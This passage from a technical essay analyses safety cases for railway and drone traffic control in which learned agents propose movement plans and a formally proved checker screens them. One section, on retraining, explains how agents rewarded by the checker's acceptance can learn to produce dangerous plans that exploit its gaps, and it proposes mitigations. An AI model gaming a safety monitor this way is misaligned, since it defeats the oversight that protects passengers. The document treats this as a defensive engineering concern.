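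Today's interlockings usually prevent this by refusing the second train. Chadwick and colleagues acknowledge that the new protection system would only stop the two movements from overlapping, and would leave the traffic management system to decide whether trains should head towards each other. They plan risk assessments to establish whether systems with basic integrity can take over such exclusions from a SIL 4 system. They also concede that removing functions from the protection system may make its safety case harder to write.

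The consequences can extend beyond delay. For some manual commands, such as overriding points or resetting an axle counter (a device that detects trains by counting their wheels), the operator makes the safety check instead of the protection system. If the merge step caused one deadlock a week that required such a command, and operators made a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 commands, the hazard rate would be

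1 / (168 × 1,000) ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

This is one dangerous mistake in 19 years, which is within the SIL 1 band. A planner classified as having no safety function would have caused it indirectly.

The integrity the merge step needs therefore depends on the hazard. Basic integrity is enough for conflicting authority, because the merge step's errors there only lead to refused requests. But if the duty holder tolerates a train being wrongly held in a tunnel at most once in 10⁷ hours, and only the planner prevents this, that planning function needs SIL 2.

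The railway could instead return the last two hazards to the protection system. The draft from Europe's Rail provides for optional safety settings that restrict movements much as fixed routes do. One setting might prevent any permission from ending inside a tunnel, and another might reserve a single-track line for one direction at a time. With such settings and complete restrictions for unsuitable routes, classifying the merge step as basic integrity would be defensible.

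### Design two: the plan as the permission

In the second design, no interlocking checks the merged plan before it reaches the trains. On-board computers treat the plan as permission to move, so an error could send two trains into the same section. The merge function needs SIL 4, and the example uses a tolerable hazard rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the strict end of the SIL 4 band.

Neither the learned agents nor the optimiser that repairs their plans could plausibly meet this target, so a checker has to examine each merged plan before it reaches the trains. Because EN 50129 does not count a planner and its checker as independent, the checker has to meet SIL 4 by itself.

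To illustrate the demands on the checker, let 3.5% of merges contain a dangerous conflict. This is the share of merges that needed repair on the Italian line, but Naldini and colleagues attribute those repairs to inconsistencies in the distant future, and their agents were not learned. The true share of dangerous plans from learned agents could be much lower or higher. At 12 merges an hour,

dangerous plans = 0.035 × 12 = 0.42 per hour

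share the checker may miss = 10⁻⁹ / 0.42 ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁹.

The checker may therefore miss one dangerous plan in 420 million. Better agents relax this requirement only in proportion to their improvement:

| Merges with a dangerous conflict | Dangerous plans per hour | Share the checker may miss |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 0.42 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ (one in 420 million) |
| 1.75% | 0.21 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁹ (one in 210 million) |
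| 0.35% | 0.042 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ (one in 42 million) |
| 0.0035% | 0.00042 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ (one in 420,000) |

Halving the agents' errors only doubles the share of dangerous plans the checker may miss. Even if the agents made a thousand times fewer errors, the checker could still miss no more than one dangerous plan in 420,000.

Tests could not establish the figure in the first row, because the statistical rule used earlier would require the checker to reject about 1.3 billion independent dangerous plans without missing one. The figure also does not suit a deterministic checker, whose misses are systematic failures, which EN 50129 does not quantify. The supplier would instead try to prove that the checker misses no plan of a specified kind, and apply the 10⁻⁹ to the checker's hardware.

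The hardware target is achievable but affects the design. If two computers must both accept a plan, and each fails once in 10,000 hours, the approximate formula for composite fail-safety gives

2 × (10⁻⁴)² × *SDT* = 10⁻⁹, so *SDT* = 0.05 hours, or three minutes.

The two computers have to detect a first fault and force a safe state within three minutes, but real plans arrive only every five minutes. Comparing their verdicts on real plans alone would therefore reveal some faults too late. Between merges, the computers also need to check test plans, including dangerous ones they should reject.

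### A specification for the checker

A plan that is safe when trains run on time can become dangerous when one runs late. If train A is due to leave section X at 10:30 and train D is due to enter it at 10:30, the planned times do not overlap, but D must not enter on time if A has broken down there. The checker therefore has to approve the order of the trains and ignore the planned times when it grants permission. It may release X to D only after detection equipment confirms that A has left.

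This is the central task of an interlocking. Design two therefore puts the interlocking's work inside the checker and adds tasks that an ordinary interlocking does not have. The checker may accept a plan only if it meets eight conditions:

1. The plan accounts for every train and restriction on a list that reaches the checker by a separate path. A train that has stopped reporting keeps its last confirmed track sections.
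2. No input is older than a fixed limit, and all inputs refer to the same version of the track map.
3. The plan gives one order of trains for each section and never allows two trains there at once.
4. All points on each path, and those that protect it from the side, have a position that suits every movement using them at the time.
5. Each train's weight, height and power supply suit every section on its path. A missing value counts as unsuitable.
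6. Every place where a train may have to wait under the plan is long enough for it and allows trains to stand there.
7. The trains' waiting relations contain no cycle.
8. The change of plan is safe even if some trains have received the new plan and others have not.

Condition 7 detects deadlock. Let A be in section 1 and B in section 2, with each train due to enter the other's section. A train leaves its section only after its front has entered the next one. In the following chain, "<" means "must happen before":

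A enters 2 < A leaves 1 < B enters 1 < B leaves 2 < A enters 2.

A would have to enter section 2 before it entered section 2, so the plan is impossible. A short program can search all such chains for a cycle, and it gives the same result every time.

When the checker rejects a new plan, it must test the current plan against the latest data before leaving it in force. If the current plan also fails, the trains must stop, where possible at places that satisfy condition 6.

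For every plan *p* and every state of the railway *x*, the supplier then has to prove

accepts(*p*, *x*) → *p* meets conditions 1 to 8 in *x*.

As with a shield, the proof does not depend on how the agents work. A checker that rejected every plan would also satisfy the statement proved, so the railway needs separate tests of how many good plans the checker accepts.

### The safety case part by part

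The definition of the system, the first of the six parts in EN 50129, is fairly simple for design two because it can treat the agents as a source of arbitrary plans. The supplier lists the versions of the checker, the track map and the interfaces. An assessor would mainly want to know whether any command can bypass the checker and reach a train, perhaps through a maintenance terminal.

The quality management report covers the people who developed the checker, the tools they used and the preparation of the track data. It does not need to show that the agents' training was well controlled, as long as no safety claim depends on the agents. An assessor might ask who verified the program that checks the proofs, but this part of the safety case can be met.

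The safety management report is the first part of the safety case to fail, because it contains the hazard log, and the five hazards above came from reasoning about a simplified railway. Signallers, drivers and maintenance staff would add others. Dispatchers could also observe the merge step in shadow mode and report every plan that the checker accepted but they considered dangerous. None of this would show that the list was complete. The eight conditions also have no operating history, unlike an interlocking's signalling principles, which have been in use for more than 150 years.

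The technical safety report contains the main engineering claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Assessor's question | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checker accepts only plans that meet the eight conditions | Mathematical proof | Does the proof cover the installed program or only a model of it? | Can hold |
| The conditions exclude every listed hazard | An argument for each hazard, reviewed by signalling engineers | What can happen after the checker accepts a plan? | Fails for a train that breaks down in a tunnel |
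| The checker always answers in time | Analysis of the longest possible calculation | What if an agent submits an extremely long plan? | Holds if the interface limits the size |
| A hardware fault leads to a safe state | Failure analysis, two computers and test plans | How quickly does the pair detect a first fault? | Can hold |
| Rejecting a plan leaves the railway safe | Proof of the rejection rule, and drills | Which older permissions remain in force? | Holds where trains have a safe place to stop |
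| The inputs are complete and correct | Separate data paths and data validation | Do the planner and checker depend on the same database? | Fails if they do |
| The agents rarely propose dangerous plans | Simulation | Why this limit, and how representative are the scenarios? | Fails at the rates SIL 4 requires |

The questions in the last row resemble those Röhrig raised about the obstacle detector. The safety case should omit that claim because the proof makes it unnecessary.

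A supplier might try to defend the claim by testing the agents every month and counting each test as a safety barrier. Röhrig considers a comparable argument unsuitable for learned obstacle detection. Periodic tests work best for equipment that wears out, and a learned detector's errors are mostly systematic.

The fifth part refers to the safety cases for train detection, points, brakes and radio. Each has application conditions, and an assessor should look for any that assume an interlocking. The safety case for the on-board computer, for example, may require permissions to come from a certified interlocking and radio block centre. Design two would break that condition even if the checker worked perfectly.

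The supplier of design two would have to conclude that a new list of conditions covers every important danger on the railway, and an assessor could reasonably reject that claim. The supplier of design one could conclude more narrowly that the merge step cannot make the protection system grant an unsafe request, provided that the protection system covers the five hazards and staff rarely have to use manual commands.

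Neither supplier could reuse another project's safety argument unchanged. Röhrig found the method developed for the obstacle detector too specific to transfer easily to other applications, and expects learned systems to keep needing their own safety arguments.

### Causes that defeat both planner and checker

The proof assumes correct data. If one in 10,000 dangerous plans involves a restriction missing from both the planner and the checker, the checker will miss

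0.42 × 10⁻⁴ = 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous plans per hour.

That is one about every 2.7 years, or 42,000 times the THR, even though the checker follows its specification every time. A second checker using the same data would miss the same plans.

The systems are likely to share data, because a single source is convenient and keeps them consistent. According to Europe's Rail, central configuration management distributes the track layout to all the systems in the European architecture. Golebniak and colleagues state that the protection system depends on correct positions for beacons and detection-section boundaries. They want engineers to use methods such as formal proof to check how the software works with each set of data.

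The architecture also changes how a map error takes effect. Engineers currently prepare and test an interlocking's logical data in advance. Chadwick and colleagues explain that the new protection system would instead derive the equivalent rules from the map while running, which will require a new way of checking and testing the data.

A merge step needs some information that does not come from the central map. Track detection can reveal a train that is missing from the plan, and a weighing device beside the line can reveal a freight train heavier than its records state. For temporary restrictions, two people could each enter the data from the original engineering notice, one for the planner and one for the checker, and a program would then compare the entries. An error in the notice would still affect both.

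Developers' assumptions can also be a common cause of failure. If the same team writes the simulator, the agents' training scenarios and the checker's conditions, a hazard nobody on the team considered will be missing from all three. The people who write the conditions should therefore work from railway rules and accident reports instead of the simulator's documentation.

### Retraining an agent

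In either design, retraining an agent does not invalidate the safety argument for the component that blocks its dangerous proposals. The railway still has to control the change, because the safety case makes assumptions about how many requests there are, how often deadlock occurs and when manual commands are needed.

| Change | Work to repeat |
|---|---|
| An agent retrained on new scenarios | Simulation and shadow operation, with limits on refused requests, deadlocks and manual commands |
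| A new type of train | The same, plus validation of the train's data and the rules for suitable routes |
| A temporary weight limit | Separate entry for planner and checker, then a comparison |
| A new kind of restriction | Hazard analysis, the checker's specification and its proof |
| A change to the checker's program | Proof, timing analysis and independent assessment |

CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026) allows the changed part of a partially modified system to comply with the current edition and the rest with the previous one. Compliance with a single edition can then no longer be claimed for the whole system, so the safety case has to record which edition each part follows.

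Competing companies make version control harder. If ten companies each retrain their agents once a month, on different days, the combination of agents changes about every three days. A two-week test of the complete group would be out of date before it ended. The infrastructure manager could set common release dates, perhaps four a year, and require every company to keep its previous version ready in case the new combination performs badly.

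Retraining can also undermine the failure budget, because the share of dangerous plans that a checker misses depends partly on the plans it receives. Agents trained with the checker earn more reward when it accepts their plans, so they may learn to produce the dangerous plans that it misses.

For example, let the checker have a gap that affects one in a million of the original agents' dangerous plans. With 0.42 dangerous plans an hour, one gets through about every 270 years. The agents are then retrained against the checker. They produce only half as many dangerous plans, but one in 1,000 of these now falls into the gap:

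0.21 × 10⁻³ = 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, or one in about six and a half months.

The agents make fewer mistakes, yet dangerous plans reach the trains almost 500 times as often. Engineers could reduce this risk by training the agents without the checker's verdicts and by keeping a second, differently written checker only for tests. If the proof is sound and the conditions are complete, the checker has no gap for the agents to exploit, but even a perfect proof does not stop them from exploiting a gap left by a hazard missing from the conditions.

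### Who answers for a joint plan

The danger in a merged plan may not come from any single agent's proposal. In the earlier example from the Italian line, trains A and D each proposed a valid path, and the overlap at section X arose only when the control centre combined them, so blaming the company whose train moved last would be arbitrary.

The railway process offers a better starting point, because it assigns duties by function:

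- Each train company answers for the data it supplies, such as the weight of its trains, and for keeping its agents to the agreed interface and release dates.
- The supplier of the merge step and checker answers for meeting their specifications.
- The infrastructure manager, as duty holder, answers for the hazard list, the THR, the choice of design and the merged plan that its control centre issues.
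- The assessor answers for an independent judgement of the evidence, but not for the plan.

The European architecture is consistent with this division. Its control is called "train-centric", but Golebniak and colleagues explain that this does not mean trains generate their own permission to move.

To be accountable for the plan, the infrastructure manager must be able to reject any company's proposal without that company's consent. Investigators also need records of every hypothesis, selection, random seed and software version, stored where a restart cannot erase them. Keeping these records conflicts with one purpose of self-organisation, which is to let companies keep their delay costs private. An independent body could hold the costs in encrypted form and release them only to accident investigators.

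These duties do not determine who would pay compensation after an accident. EN 50129 is a technical standard, and CENELEC notes that it does not even define the approval process for safety authorities. The companies would need a contract that covers losses from a plan in which every participant followed the rules.

### Transfer to drone traffic

A controller for delivery drones could work in much the same way. Each drone's agent would propose flight paths for itself and nearby drones, the agents would agree, and a merge step would combine their selections. The main difference is that a drone in the air cannot stop safely for long. A drone with rotors drains its battery while hovering, and a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving.

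This changes what rejection means. When a checker rejects a train's new plan and the current one is no longer usable, the train can normally brake and wait. A drone would run out of energy. The checker therefore has to secure an escape before the drone takes off and preserve it throughout the flight. It may accept a new plan only if, at every moment until the next decision, each drone has a reserved landing place and a free path to it, and

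energy left ≥ energy needed to reach the landing place and land + reserve.

All the escapes must also work at the same time, since a radio failure could affect every drone at once. The railway template needs five conditions, and drone traffic meets them less easily:

| Condition | Railway | Drone traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers can state the hazards as rules about the plan and the state | Largely, with long experience | Less completely, because of gusts, birds and people on the ground |
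| Sensors independent of the agents show where the vehicles are | Track detection | Difficult if drones report their own positions and other aircraft do not report at all |
| A safe state is always within reach | Usually, by braking | Only with reserved landing places and enough energy |
| Every command passes through the checker | Possible, if trains obey no other permission | Possible only if all operators share a checker or coordinate their reservations |
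| One body answers for the complete plan | The infrastructure manager | Someone has to be appointed if several traffic services share the airspace |

The third condition limits the amount of traffic. Let *L* be the number of landing places, *B* the minutes of flight that every drone has left, *f* the minutes needed to reach a landing place and *c* the minutes each landing takes. If all the drones have to land at once, and they divide evenly among the landing places, the number *N* in the air must satisfy

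*N* ≤ *L* × (*B* − *f*) / *c*.

Six minutes of battery less two minutes of flight leaves time for four one-minute landings at each of the five landing places, so the limit is 20 drones. The checker would have to keep the twenty-first on the ground, however good its proposed path was. If strong wind increased the flight time to three minutes, the limit would fall to 15. With 20 drones already in the air, five would lose their guaranteed escape even though no agent had changed its plan, so the checker has to allow for the worst expected wind before take-off.
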